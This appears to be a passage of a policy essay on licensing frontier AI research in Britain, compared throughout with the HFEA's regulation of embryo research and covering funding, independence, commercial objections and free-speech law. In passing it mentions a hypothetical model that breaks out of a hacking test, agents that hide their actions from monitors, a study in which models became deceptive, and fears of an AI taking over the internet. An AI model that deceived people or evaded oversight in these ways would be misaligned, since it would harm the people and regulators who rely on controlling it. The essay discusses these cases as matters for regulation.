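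Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, recommend a similar waiting period for supervisors who want to move to an AI laboratory. They concede that it won't make anyone fully independent, because people capable of supervising a laboratory have often worked for one or will later do so. The waiting period also makes recruitment harder. At the rate the HFEA offers its next chair, full-time pay would be about £79,000 to £118,000, far less than a leading AI researcher can earn, and the researcher would also have to wait before joining a laboratory.

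In *How we can engineer an independent genetics body*, Mary Warnock (1999) argued for a standing commission, modelled on her old committee, whose members would have no political or commercial interests that might conflict with their impartiality. But she thought that political cynicism had grown, with reason, and that it had become hard to believe that anyone could set up such a body or that people would listen to it. She found some hope in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which had three separate funders and which she considered genuinely independent.

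### What lay members could judge

Lay members can notice when a company has not answered a reviewer's question, or has answered an easier one, even though they can't work out whether a monitoring system would catch an agent that hid its actions. The invented company Larkfield, for example, answered an easier question when it responded to its model's break-ins by pointing to its competitors.

Lay members are also well placed to ask who would be harmed if an experiment failed, and whether the company had kept its earlier promises. They can insist that the company state in plain words, before the run, which results would make it stop the experiment. These questions matter because the limits ministers set would leave room for judgement, and technical members may be too used to the industry's habits to question them.

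When the HFEA's committee decides whether clinics may test embryos for an inherited condition, it receives an expert review and a statement from Genetic Alliance, a patients' group, on what living with the condition is like. Members said in November 2025 that they valued this. An AI committee could ask for a statement from people outside the company who would be exposed to a failed experiment, such as those who run hospital networks. It should also give lay members their own technical adviser, because otherwise they are likely to defer to whichever expert on the board sounds most confident.

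### How much money, and from whom

In February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked existing regulators whether they could cope with AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said money was the greatest obstacle. Her commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35 per cent cut. The regulators told the committee that the law on discrimination and rights was largely adequate, but that they lacked the capacity to enforce it and so mostly acted after harm had happened.

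The regulators wanted better coordination between regulators rather than a single powerful one, because AI has so many uses. They have an interest in this outcome, since a new body might take money and work from them. Coordination still makes sense for AI used in hiring or broadcasting, but it does not cover frontier research. The HFEA could not easily fill that gap. Its staff told the board in November 2025 that they lacked the expertise to assess the algorithms in AI tools that clinics use.

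AISI has much more money than the HFEA. According to DSIT, its budget was £66 million in 2025–26 and will be £60 million a year until 2029–30. That is nearly nine times the HFEA's operating income, but far less than developers spend. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that, in eleven months, Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power, with many of the commitments spread over years. For a closer comparison, renting Larkfield's 100,000 chips for 111 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $530 million. AISI's annual budget, roughly $80 million, would pay for about 17 days.

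A regulator doesn't have to match this, because checking a training run costs much less than carrying it out. A staff of 150, at an average cost of £200,000 each including pensions and overheads, would cost £30 million a year. That is more than four times the HFEA's income, but split equally between four developers it would be only £7.5 million each.

Whether AI developers' money would compromise the regulator depends mostly on whether they could withhold it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Enron, the American energy company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions while Andersen approved its accounts. Enron could have hired another auditor, but a fertility clinic can't choose another regulator and owes its fees even if it dislikes its last inspection. A compulsory levy on AI developers would work the same way, provided the amount did not depend on how many licences the regulator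 granted.

A levy has another weakness when there are so few payers. If one of four companies left Britain, a quarter of the income would go with it, and the regulator would know this when it considered refusing that company a licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that no contributor should provide more than 20 per cent of the money for the independent body they propose. Four developers could then pay at most 80 per cent, and the government would have to pay the rest. Relying completely on government would be no safer, as the Equality and Human Rights Commission's frozen budget shows. The law could set the regulator's income for five years at a time and require the Treasury to replace the levy of any company that left.

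### Should AISI become the regulator?

Giving AISI legal powers would be quicker than building a second organisation, because AISI already employs people who can test frontier models. But the Commons business committee wants the new regulator to be separate from AISI, and there are good reasons for this.

The first is AISI's position in government. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of DSIT and reports that its funding is part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Up to £500 million is also going to a new Sovereign AI Unit. A department trying to build up the AI industry should not also decide which of that industry's experiments to forbid.

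The AI Security Institute (AISI) also helps companies improve their safeguards. If it granted licences, it might have to judge safeguards it had helped design, which is close to Jones's complaint about the HFEA. Companies might also tell AISI less about their mistakes if the same staff could punish them. Giving inspectors a legal right to see records would reduce this problem, but people can volunteer information that inspectors wouldn't think to request.

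If the regulator were separate from AISI, the two would compete for the same small group of specialists, and a regulator without its own testers would have to accept AISI's results on trust. The HFEA can combine inspection and licensing because its board members, not its inspectors, decide on new research. For AI, it would probably be better for the regulator to commission tests from AISI and make the decisions itself, with enough technical staff to question the results. The regulator could then also inspect AISI's test environment, whereas an AISI with licensing powers would have to inspect its own.

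### A body that could only publish

Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe a weaker body that would not need an Act of Parliament. It would ask AI companies, and the funds that invest in them, three questions: who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. An acceptable answer would include a named person, a date and a measurable number. It would also identify a power to stop work that somebody had used or tested, or admit that nobody had done so. The body would publish each answer with its verdict and reasons, and update them every six months.

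The body would have five to seven members, from fields such as AI safety, public health, law and investment. No company or investment fund that it judges would have a seat. Members would serve for three years, and only a majority of their fellow members could remove them, which would protect them from ministers better than the HFEA's rules do. Participating companies and investors would pay into a common fund. If none had taken part after two years, the body would close.

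The paper compares its proposal to Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose senior judges say publicly whether a proposed law is sound but cannot block it. A Swedish government that ignores the judges must defend its bill in parliament. An AI company would face no such debate, so the pressure would have to come from customers and investors. The paper's authors hope that hospitals and pension funds will refuse to deal with companies that can't answer. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may gain if the idea is adopted.

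This body could start work years before a statutory regulator, and it could question American companies as easily as British ones. Its reports would give a later regulator a record of what each company had promised. But it would not inspect models or certify them as safe. A company could name an executive, give a date and a number, demonstrate its stop procedure, and still run a reckless experiment. Its proponents accept that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions in law. Until then, a company that disliked the body's verdict could stop answering its questions, and the body could only publish the refusal.

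## The objection from commercial interests

A refused licence could cost an AI company hundreds of millions of pounds, whereas a bad verdict from a body that can only publish its findings would embarrass it. Opponents of licensing expect it to delay products, push investment abroad and shield the biggest firms from competition. They also doubt that a British regulator could reach most frontier research. Embryo scientists had less reason to object, because a team that waits four months for an HFEA licence has no customers to lose, though a rival may publish first.

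### What delay would cost

The regulator's fees would hardly matter to a frontier developer. A levy of £7.5 million a year, or about $10 million, is roughly 2 per cent of the $530 million that the invented company Larkfield would spend renting chips for one training run.

Delay could cost far more. Suppose Larkfield expects its model to earn $3 billion in the year before a better one replaces it. If a licence delays the launch by two months and the replacement still arrives on schedule, Larkfield loses about $500 million, nearly as much as it spent on chips. If the same rule delays every competitor, customers can't switch to a rival's new model, and much of the money arrives later.

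The commercial harm from a licensing delay depends on whether competitors face it too. A British licence for training would delay companies that train in Britain, while their rivals could train elsewhere and still sell to British customers. A licence for selling in Britain would apply equally to all of them. The HFEA licenses the research itself, so the commercial objection would apply most strongly to an AI regulator that copied it.

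GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK, or about 26 models, and 11 per cent in the EU. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases to regulation.

That supports the objection, but most of the trouble came from data protection law. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, although its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only after the study ended. Britain never had to wait for the model ranked most capable at the time.

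The EU had more delays than the UK even though their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes this to tougher enforcement and to European regulators taking longer to explain how the law applied to language models. If that is right, both strictness and uncertainty deter companies, and a licensing body could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its tests. But the researchers had to judge causes from public sources, and a company with an unfinished product has a motive to blame the regulator. None of these laws required permission to train a model, so we can't tell from the figures how much delay a licensing committee would cause.

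Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites the same percentages as evidence that regulation is already delaying British access to frontier models. Her claim is out of date, because the study found no delayed or withheld public releases in the first five months of 2026. It also reports that American export controls led Anthropic to pull two models, and suggests that Washington's security concerns may now be a bigger barrier than European regulation.

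### The government's case for regulating use

Labour came to power in 2024 promising legislation to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models. *The upcoming King's Speech*, a March 2026 opinion piece in Computer Weekly, complains that the government had produced neither a bill nor a consultation in twenty months. In a Lords debate on 4 June, the Conservative peer Lord Harper asked why ministers had changed their approach.

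Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand their own sectors, including the risks to consumers and the balance between established firms and newcomers. The government therefore wants to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Hansard (2026). In January it had asked 19 regulators each for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI. Its regulating for growth Bill would let businesses test new products in regulatory sandboxes across the economy. Ministers have not presented the Bill as a way of controlling frontier research.

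Lord Harper doesn't want a single AI regulator either. He would pass a short Act requiring existing regulators to follow common principles, which they would balance against their duties to support growth and innovation. He warned against a repeat of the Online Safety Act, with Parliament still discussing the legislation seven years later while the technology moved on. That fear is reasonable, because the HFEA has also waited a long time for reform.

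In July the government again told peers that it preferred "context-specific regulation", because the same technology might help to discover a drug or save a teacher time (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A peer who advises a law firm replied that regulating sector by sector would leave gaps in accountability, and that both investors and citizens needed clear and consistent rules.

The government's tone changed more than its policy in the autumn. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told the Commons business committee that safety was the overriding priority and that the government was examining how existing institutions needed to respond. At his party's conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). By 12 October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace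 Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). In December the government was still putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

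Regulating use makes sense for most AI, but a model in training doesn't belong to a sector yet. If it breaks out of a hacking test before anyone has used it to diagnose a patient or decide a loan, the regulators of medicine and finance have no reason to be watching. The ministers' argument is therefore a weak objection to a small regulator for frontier laboratories, which would leave hospitals and banks to their current regulators.

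Narayan's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, also included a historical example that weakens the case for voluntary testing. He recalled that early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He used the story to argue that a government needs expertise as well as laws. But those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, a right AISI's staff don't have at AI laboratories.

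### Whether companies would leave

The clearest recent case of a company abandoning a British project is OpenAI's withdrawal earlier in 2026 from a data centre project with the British cloud company Nscale. OpenAI cited regulation and energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Narayan, the AI minister, disputed that British rules and electricity prices were prohibitive. Britain had no AI licensing law at the time, and nobody outside the company can tell how much regulation mattered compared with energy costs. The episode does show that a developer will drop a large British project when it dislikes the terms.

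But light regulation hasn't given Britain many frontier developers. Narayan told MPs in July that none of the leading companies was incorporated in Britain or trained its models here, and blamed failures by the state and the technology sector over the past fifteen years. His account plays down Google DeepMind's presence in London. He also said the United States had 75 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, while Britain "barely features" (evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The University of Surrey also describes Britain as having deep research strength but little frontier development of its own.

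Britain therefore has few large training runs to lose, but it does have researchers. A company can move a training run to a data centre in another country more easily than it can move its staff, so a licence that covered any run designed in Britain would be harder to avoid than one that covered only runs on chips in Britain. But the broader licence would also give Google DeepMind a reason to hire new researchers in California instead.

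Where a model is trained can already affect copyright claims in the UK. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a developer based in London, over the images used to train its picture generator. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped the part of its claim about training. It is unclear from the case whether Stability AI had trained abroad to avoid British law, but a company could train abroad to avoid needing a British licence.

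Ministers also fear losing access to foreign models. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to examine closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He argued that the companies cooperate because AISI is good at testing. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had won such access through legislation. He saw no reason to replace a method that worked, though he didn't rule out putting it into law later. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that Britain was relying on the "good graces" of the Americans.

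Both sides may be right. Compulsion might make the companies less willing to give access, and no similar country has tried it, so neither side can point to a result. But Narayan himself called the present access "tenuous". The committee's chair said the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in the preceding weeks, even though Britain had no licensing law that could have prompted the delay.

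### Whether a licence would protect the largest companies

Regulation often favours big companies because they can spread its cost over more sales. The effect here would depend on the threshold and on how the regulator raised its money. At the prices in the Larkfield example, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $55 million and one of 10^25 costs about $5.5 million. A flat levy of $10 million would add less than a fifth to the cost of the larger run but nearly triple the cost of the smaller one.

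Parliament could avoid most of this by charging in proportion to training compute. If Larkfield paid $10 million for its run of 9.6 × 10^26 operations, a company training with 10^25 would pay about $100,000. Paperwork is harder to reduce in proportion, because a small developer also needs a safety case and may have only two people to write it, while Google has a department. The HFEA's practice of advising applicants before they apply would help newcomers most.

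OpenAI advocated licensing for frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Critics could say that it wanted a barrier against competitors, but a company sincerely worried about its technology would also have supported licensing, so OpenAI's support proves little about its motives. By October 2026 it was asking British MPs for much less. That is odd for a company that expected licensing to protect it, though American politics had also turned against regulation by then.

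An exemption for small companies can't remove the problem entirely, because a newcomer that wants to challenge the leaders must eventually train a model as large as theirs. Its experiment is then as dangerous as theirs and needs the same scrutiny. The regulator could still publish how long each application took, so anyone could see whether newcomers waited longer.

### Whether clear law helped British science

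Supporters of the HFEA model, such as Verity Harding, answer the commercial objection by arguing that the clarity of the embryo settlement helped British life sciences to grow.

For embryo research itself, they have a good case, because the likely alternative was a ban. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped scientists from using human embryos in research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the available time. The 1990 Act ended the uncertainty about a ban and gave scientists a lawful way to work.

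Some researchers also moved to countries with more favourable rules. Roger Pedersen, a stem cell biologist, left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge in 2001, while American politicians were arguing over whether to fund research on embryonic stem cells. That August President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to existing cell lines.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates that American output in the field fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level after the restriction. Most of the loss came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, largely because of scientists at elite universities and those who worked with partners abroad. This is better evidence of cause than one professor's move, because the study compares actual output with an estimate of output without the restriction. But the restriction limited public money, and a frontier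 AI company doesn't depend on grants.

The wider claim about life sciences is much weaker. At the end of 2025 only 23 centres in the UK held embryo research licences, far too few to explain the success of a national industry. Britain had strong drug companies before 1990, as well as the National Health Service, good universities and wealthy medical charities. Germany's 1990 embryo protection law prohibits destructive embryo research, yet the country has a large pharmaceutical industry. The United States has the world's biggest biotechnology industry and no equivalent of the HFEA.

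The German ban was at least as clear as the British Act, so clarity alone can't have helped embryo researchers, who needed permission to do their work. AI developers already have permission, so they would gain from a licensing law only if it saved them from something worse, such as a ban passed in a hurry after a serious accident. It might do so, and the bills from Sobel and Sanders show that some legislators are ready to propose a ban. But a company with a product to launch next month may not want to accept regulation now to guard against a ban that might never come.

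Supporters of regulation also point to financial technology, where just under a hundred jurisdictions have copied Britain's regulatory sandbox, according to Computer Weekly. This is good evidence that regulators like sandboxes, but finding out whether sandboxes attract investment would require comparing similar firms inside and outside them.

### Fertility clinics and unproven extras

The HFEA has more experience of commercial pressure in its other job, regulating treatment. The health service paid for about 27 per cent of IVF cycles in the UK in 2023, down from 35 per cent in 2019, and most of the others were private. Clinics compete for private patients partly by offering "add-ons", optional extras supposed to improve the chance of having a baby. In a 2018 HFEA survey, about three quarters of recent patients reported having at least one add-on.

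One add-on is endometrial scratching, in which a doctor or nurse scratches the lining of the womb before treatment in the hope of helping an embryo implant. Clinics had been selling it for years when Lensen and colleagues (2019) reported a trial that randomly assigned 1,364 women to have the procedure or not. The live birth rate was 26.1 per cent in both groups.

The HFEA rates the evidence for common add-ons and publishes the ratings for patients. It can't cap clinics' prices or fine a clinic that oversells a treatment. It could arguably do more with its existing powers, because the 1990 Act requires the person responsible at each clinic to ensure that "suitable practices" are used, and the HFEA could declare a useless add-on unsuitable. It would then have to be ready to defend that decision in court, and to threaten a clinic's licence over a procedure whose harm to patients is mostly financial.

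A scientist must persuade the HFEA in advance that an experiment needs human embryos, but a clinic can usually offer an add-on treatment within its existing licence, leaving the HFEA to make the case against it while patients are asking for it. An AI regulator that could act only after launch would be in the same weak position, because hospitals and banks would already be relying on the product. This favours approval before training or release over a power to intervene later. The regulator would also need to be able to impose fines large enough to deter companies, since closing a company is too harsh a penalty for exaggerating the results of a safety test.

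An AI regulator would face an industry with far more money than the one the HFEA regulates. If each of the 100,000 or so cycles of fertility treatment and freezing in 2024 had cost £5,000, the total would have been about £500 million, not much more than the cost of Larkfield's chips for a single run. Anthropic's reported commitments to buy computing power could be worth nearly 800 times that total, though spread over several years.

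### When executives ask to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay with a three-part plan for developing AI at a "balanced rate". He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, and worried that within six to twelve months an AI might be able to lead a swarm that took over the entire internet. Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the essay, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. Amodei followed it in November with an outline for legislation, which also called for audits and independent evaluators (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

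A simple model with two developers explains why the heads of competing companies don't slow down even though they want to. The figures are invented and show each company's annual profit in billions of dollars, minus the expected cost of accidents.

| | Company B races | Company B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Company A races | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 14, B earns 7 |
| Company A slows down | A earns 7, B earns 14 | A earns 12, B earns 12 |

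Each of the two companies earns more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and each earns 10, although each would earn 12 if both slowed down. A law that made both slow down would leave them better off.

If the executives' position is sincere, they can object only to delay that their rivals don't share. That objection applies directly to a British licence. If only company A trained in Britain, the law would cut its profit from 10 to 7 and leave company B free to race. The call for a slower pace therefore supports American or international rules much more than a British regulator acting alone.

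Executives may also support a slowdown out of self-interest. A slowdown tends to keep the leading companies ahead, and an executive gives up nothing by supporting a rule that may never pass. One way to test their commitment would be to ask each of them to accept a specific limit, such as a cap on training compute for the next year, on condition that the others did too. A leader who only wanted credit for supporting a slowdown would probably object to whatever limit was proposed.

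The American government could bind most of these companies, but President Donald Trump has rejected the idea. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham hopes to agree his Manchester Compact at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, and developers could train several more generations of models before then.

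### What Britain could enforce alone

The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* (2026) likens peers who want to regulate superintelligence to the emperor Caligula declaring war on Neptune. Narayan made the same point to MPs, saying that Britain could not stop American models and had no legal authority over openly distributed models from China. But Britain does control its own territory, market and public spending.

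Territory matters more than it used to, partly because of the government's growth policy. Narayan said he had negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips to come to the UK, the largest deployment in Europe and also the number Larkfield would use. If the chips were as fast as Larkfield's and worked together in one place, a company could complete a training run of nearly 10^27 operations in Britain in less than four months. Ministers can't easily argue both that Britain is about to have this capacity and that it has no frontier training to regulate.

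Backbenchers proposed a way to use this control in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. The amendment would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, and could have challenged an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government rejected the idea. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a switch would need international agreement to be effective. That is true of a model with copies in several countries, but less true of a training run, which can be stopped by shutting down the chips it runs on.

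Regulating sales would reach further. Britain could bar a company from selling a frontier model here unless it proved that it had trained and tested the model safely, wherever it did the work. The medicines regulator already inspects factories abroad that supply British patients. Such a rule would also remove the advantage of moving a training run overseas. But companies might leave Britain out, since it accounts for only about 3 per cent of the world economy. In GovAI's data, Meta delayed or withheld about 15 per cent of its releases in the UK, so the threat is credible, even though the very best models always arrived on time.

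Public purchasing is the easiest of the three to use. A peer put the government's planned spending on its own use of AI at £3 billion, and ministers could decline to buy from a developer that refused inspection. In August they proposed letting the government order essential services, such as water and energy companies, to stop buying from a supplier that posed a serious security risk (ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). They had hostile states in mind, but Parliament could write a similar rule for unsafe AI research. Hospitals and power companies would then lose access to some of the best tools for defending their networks, so the government would need to be sure that another supplier's model was good enough.

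Ministers have also begun to claim some authority over foreign developers. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the same bill, covering cyber incidents that involve AI. Smith describes it as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and to sanction those that refuse. Jack Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, reads it much more narrowly. According to Miller's *Cyber security*, the clause lets the government gather information after somebody has lost control or oversight of an agent, and companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Consultation and secondary legislation are due to settle the details (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

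If Smith is at least partly right about the clause, the government has accepted that a British law can apply to a company in San Francisco. Enforcing it would still depend on whether the company wanted British customers. A regulator that relied on this would do best to start with a few demands that developers could easily meet, such as reporting incidents and letting inspectors see test records, because a company is unlikely to leave the British market over those. It would be much more likely to leave if it needed a British licence for a training run in Texas, and its British customers would be among those harmed.

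## The objection from researchers' freedom and enthusiasm

Many researchers would oppose a licence even if it didn't lose them any customers. They claim that scientists have a right to inquire and publish their findings, that outsiders can't judge technical work and will block useful discoveries, and that scientists can govern themselves. These claims are independent, though people often conflate them. For example, a scientist could have no right to run a dangerous experiment and still be the best judge of whether it was dangerous.

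### The freedom to inquire and publish

The right to publish an opinion doesn't include the right to run whatever experiments might inform it. British embryologists have worked under this distinction since 1991. The 1990 Act limits what they may do with embryos, but they can campaign against the 14-day rule, and they don't need the HFEA's approval to publish papers.

According to *CRISPR Democracy* in Issues in Science and Technology, many American geneticists in the 1970s believed they had a constitutional right to pursue research so long as it harmed no one. That condition greatly weakens the objection, because the dispute is about who decides whether an experiment might harm someone. The claim still had political force. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), the governor of New York vetoed a bill on genetic research in 1977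 as a restriction of academic freedom, after furious lobbying by biologists.

The line between publishing research and doing it is less clear in AI than in embryology. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights has a working tool, whereas a paper about an edited embryo provides only information. A regulator could control the release of weights and leave papers alone, though a paper that explains how to train a dangerous model cheaply would still be a hard case.

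British law would probably allow such a regulator. The Human Rights Act 1998 protects freedom of expression but permits restrictions that are necessary for public safety, and the courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. But most frontier developers are American, and American courts could strike down a similar law passed by Congress.

### What the First Amendment might protect

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how it would affect requiring developers to get approval for their models and classifying AI research as secret, as the United States does with nuclear weapon designs. They conclude that an approval requirement would probably survive in court and that secrecy would be much harder to defend.

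Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They don't expect courts to protect the weights, which people can't read and which serve as instructions to a machine. A licence might still count as a "prior restraint", which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. They call licensing an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government must justify each refusal. A rule that ignores the content of speech would not need these safeguards. They think an outright ban on development would be riskier.

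Classifying research would be a "classic" prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a district court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the government better evidence, but that damage was not irreparable.

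Their confidence in licensing is open to dispute. They want developers to make a safety case before starting work, which puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but one of their four safeguards puts it on the government. The HFEA also expects the applicant to show that a project is necessary. This conflict may not rule out licensing, since in 1990 some US Supreme Court justices were willing to relieve a city of that burden when it licensed adult businesses. But an American court could well refuse to let a regulator reject a project merely because the developer had not proved it safe.

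Mark and Scher also play down how badly one licensing scheme fared. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program as academic work, and the government said he needed an export licence to publish it. Mark and Scher stress that the courts protected his program only because he used it to communicate with other researchers. But in 1999 a panel of appeal judges also ruled against the licensing rules, because the rules gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked proper safeguards. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but never did because the government relaxed its rules. The ruling is not binding, but it shows how a carelessly written AI law could fail.

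Mark and Scher's use of *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is another weak point. In that 2010 case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in skills such as conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher infer that uncertain future harm could also justify restricting the release of a model. But the ruling concerned help coordinated with named groups and did not restrict independent speech, and a developer that publishes weights for everyone does not coordinate with a terrorist who downloads them.

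Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, instead argues that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data, sets a model's aims and designs its guardrails. The free speech group FIRE takes a similar view of fine-tuning in *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem*. If they are right, the government would find it hard to defend an order to train a model not to discuss certain weapons, because the order would regulate content. An order to keep the weights on a secure server would not, so a licence based on security and containment would be the most likely to survive a legal challenge in America.

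Recent rulings give each side some support. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an appeals court accepted that code can be protected speech. The court still ruled against Defense Distributed, which wanted to share designs for 3D-printed guns, because the group hadn't shown that its code was expressive. In March The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that a court had found California's law on disclosing training data probably constitutional. But in June Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warned in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws requiring disclosure may violate the First Amendment. Companies that will fight having to describe their data will certainly fight having to ask permission.

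### Whether outsiders can judge the work

Researchers have good reason to fear rules written by people who don't understand the work. In 1976 Britain's Health and Safety Commission proposed controls on genetic manipulation that would have covered traditional methods geneticists had used for years without harm. *Risk and regulatory culture* (Huzair, 2020) recounts *New Scientist*'s complaint that the proposal's author seemed not to know what genetic engineering was. An equally careless definition in an AI law could stop harmless work at universities.

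But experts can also be outsiders when judging the risks of their research. At the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic research, Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics, asked which members of an expert panel had handled organisms that cause them. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that the panel members, who understood genes but not outbreaks, sheepishly admitted that they had all probably had too little experience. A machine learning researcher is in the same position when judging whether a model could help someone spread a virus.

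Ordinary citizens have also set rules for research. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held angry hearings on genetic research. A citizen-led board, whose members weren't experts in the field, then spent months writing guidelines for it. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* credits those guidelines with helping to make the city a world centre of biotechnology. The two universities probably mattered much more, but the board didn't drive the industry away.

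The best example of reviewers rejecting a valuable idea involves scientists, not laypeople. In 1971 Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, whose work later led to the birth of Louise Brown, applied for funding from the Medical Research Council (MRC), the government's main funder of medical research. One of their aims was to test embryos for inherited disease before transfer. Expert referees called this "fanciful" and "complicated and unnecessary", according to archival research in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011). The MRC refused the application. In 1990, doctors achieved the first pregnancies using embryos tested this way.

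The MRC could deny Edwards and Steptoe funding but could not stop their research, so they carried on without its money. If they had needed a licence and the same referees had advised the licensing committee, IVF might have come much later, or first in another country. This is a strong argument against letting a single body decide which research is promising. A licensing committee should judge whether an experiment is safe and let funders judge its scientific merit, except when the risk is so high that only a large benefit could justify it.

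Safety research is especially vulnerable to this kind of mistake because its experiments can look perverse. Mark and Scher cite work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained language models to write insecure code and found that some also became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. A cautious committee might have asked why anybody would want to make a model worse. A law that covered only very large training runs would not have applied to this experiment.

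### What enthusiasm is good for

People who love a problem usually know the most about it, and a regulator that shut them out would make worse decisions. Edwards had suggested testing embryos as early as 1965, and he saw possibilities that the referees missed. At a meeting in 1986 he learned of a new way to copy tiny amounts of DNA and reportedly danced around the room, shouting, correctly, that it could be done.

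Enthusiasm also affects what people notice. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to combine genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters with genes from bacteria. Robert Pollack, who studied such viruses elsewhere, heard that the hybrid might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut, and telephoned Berg to object. Berg's team had been thinking about how to move genes between cells. Fredrickson writes that molecular biologists in general worried more about keeping ahead of their competitors than about germs. Some transferred virus cultures by sucking them by mouth into a glass tube plugged with cotton.

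Political pressure can change an expert's forecast too. Anne McLaren, the embryologist on the Warnock committee, wrote in July 1984 that testing embryos could "only be considered as a last resort". In March 1985, a month after MPs had voted for a bill to ban embryo research, she wrote with a colleague that the means were "just around the corner". The technique worked within five years, so the later forecast was better, but no breakthrough in those eight months explains the change.

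Pollack was close enough to the work to understand it but had no stake in that experiment. An AI regulator should look for reviewers like him. It could ask the enthusiasts what an experiment might teach and how to carry it out, and have somebody else assess what might go wrong.

### Geneticists govern themselves

Berg postponed his experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to pause some work with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. About 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the work. Sixteen reporters and a few lawyers also attended.

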